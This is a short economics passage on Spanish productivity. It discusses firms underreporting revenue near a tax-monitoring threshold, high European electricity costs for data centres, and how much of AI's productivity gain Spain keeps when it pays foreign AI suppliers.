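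Taxes may lead some Spanish firms to stay small or to underreport their revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, in *Under the Radar* (2018), found that an unusual number of Spanish firms reported revenue just below €6 million, above which a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms more closely. Many probably hid sales instead of turning customers away, so the finding is better evidence of tax evasion than of lost growth.

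Energy prices matter more for building AI than for using it. Draghi's report found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which discourages building data centres in Europe. But a lawyer in Seville can use a model that runs in Virginia, and the time she saves still raises Spanish productivity.

In that case, Spain loses part of the money. If AI saves the lawyer's firm €100 and the firm pays an American supplier €20, Spain gains €80. If the supplier can raise its fee to €80, Spain gains only €20. Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister, argued in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that the owners of large digital platforms increasingly live on rents of this kind, which they can charge because other businesses depend on them. On this view, AI could make European workers faster without making Europe much richer. How far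 that happens depends on whether customers can switch suppliers, and free models that anyone can download make switching easier.
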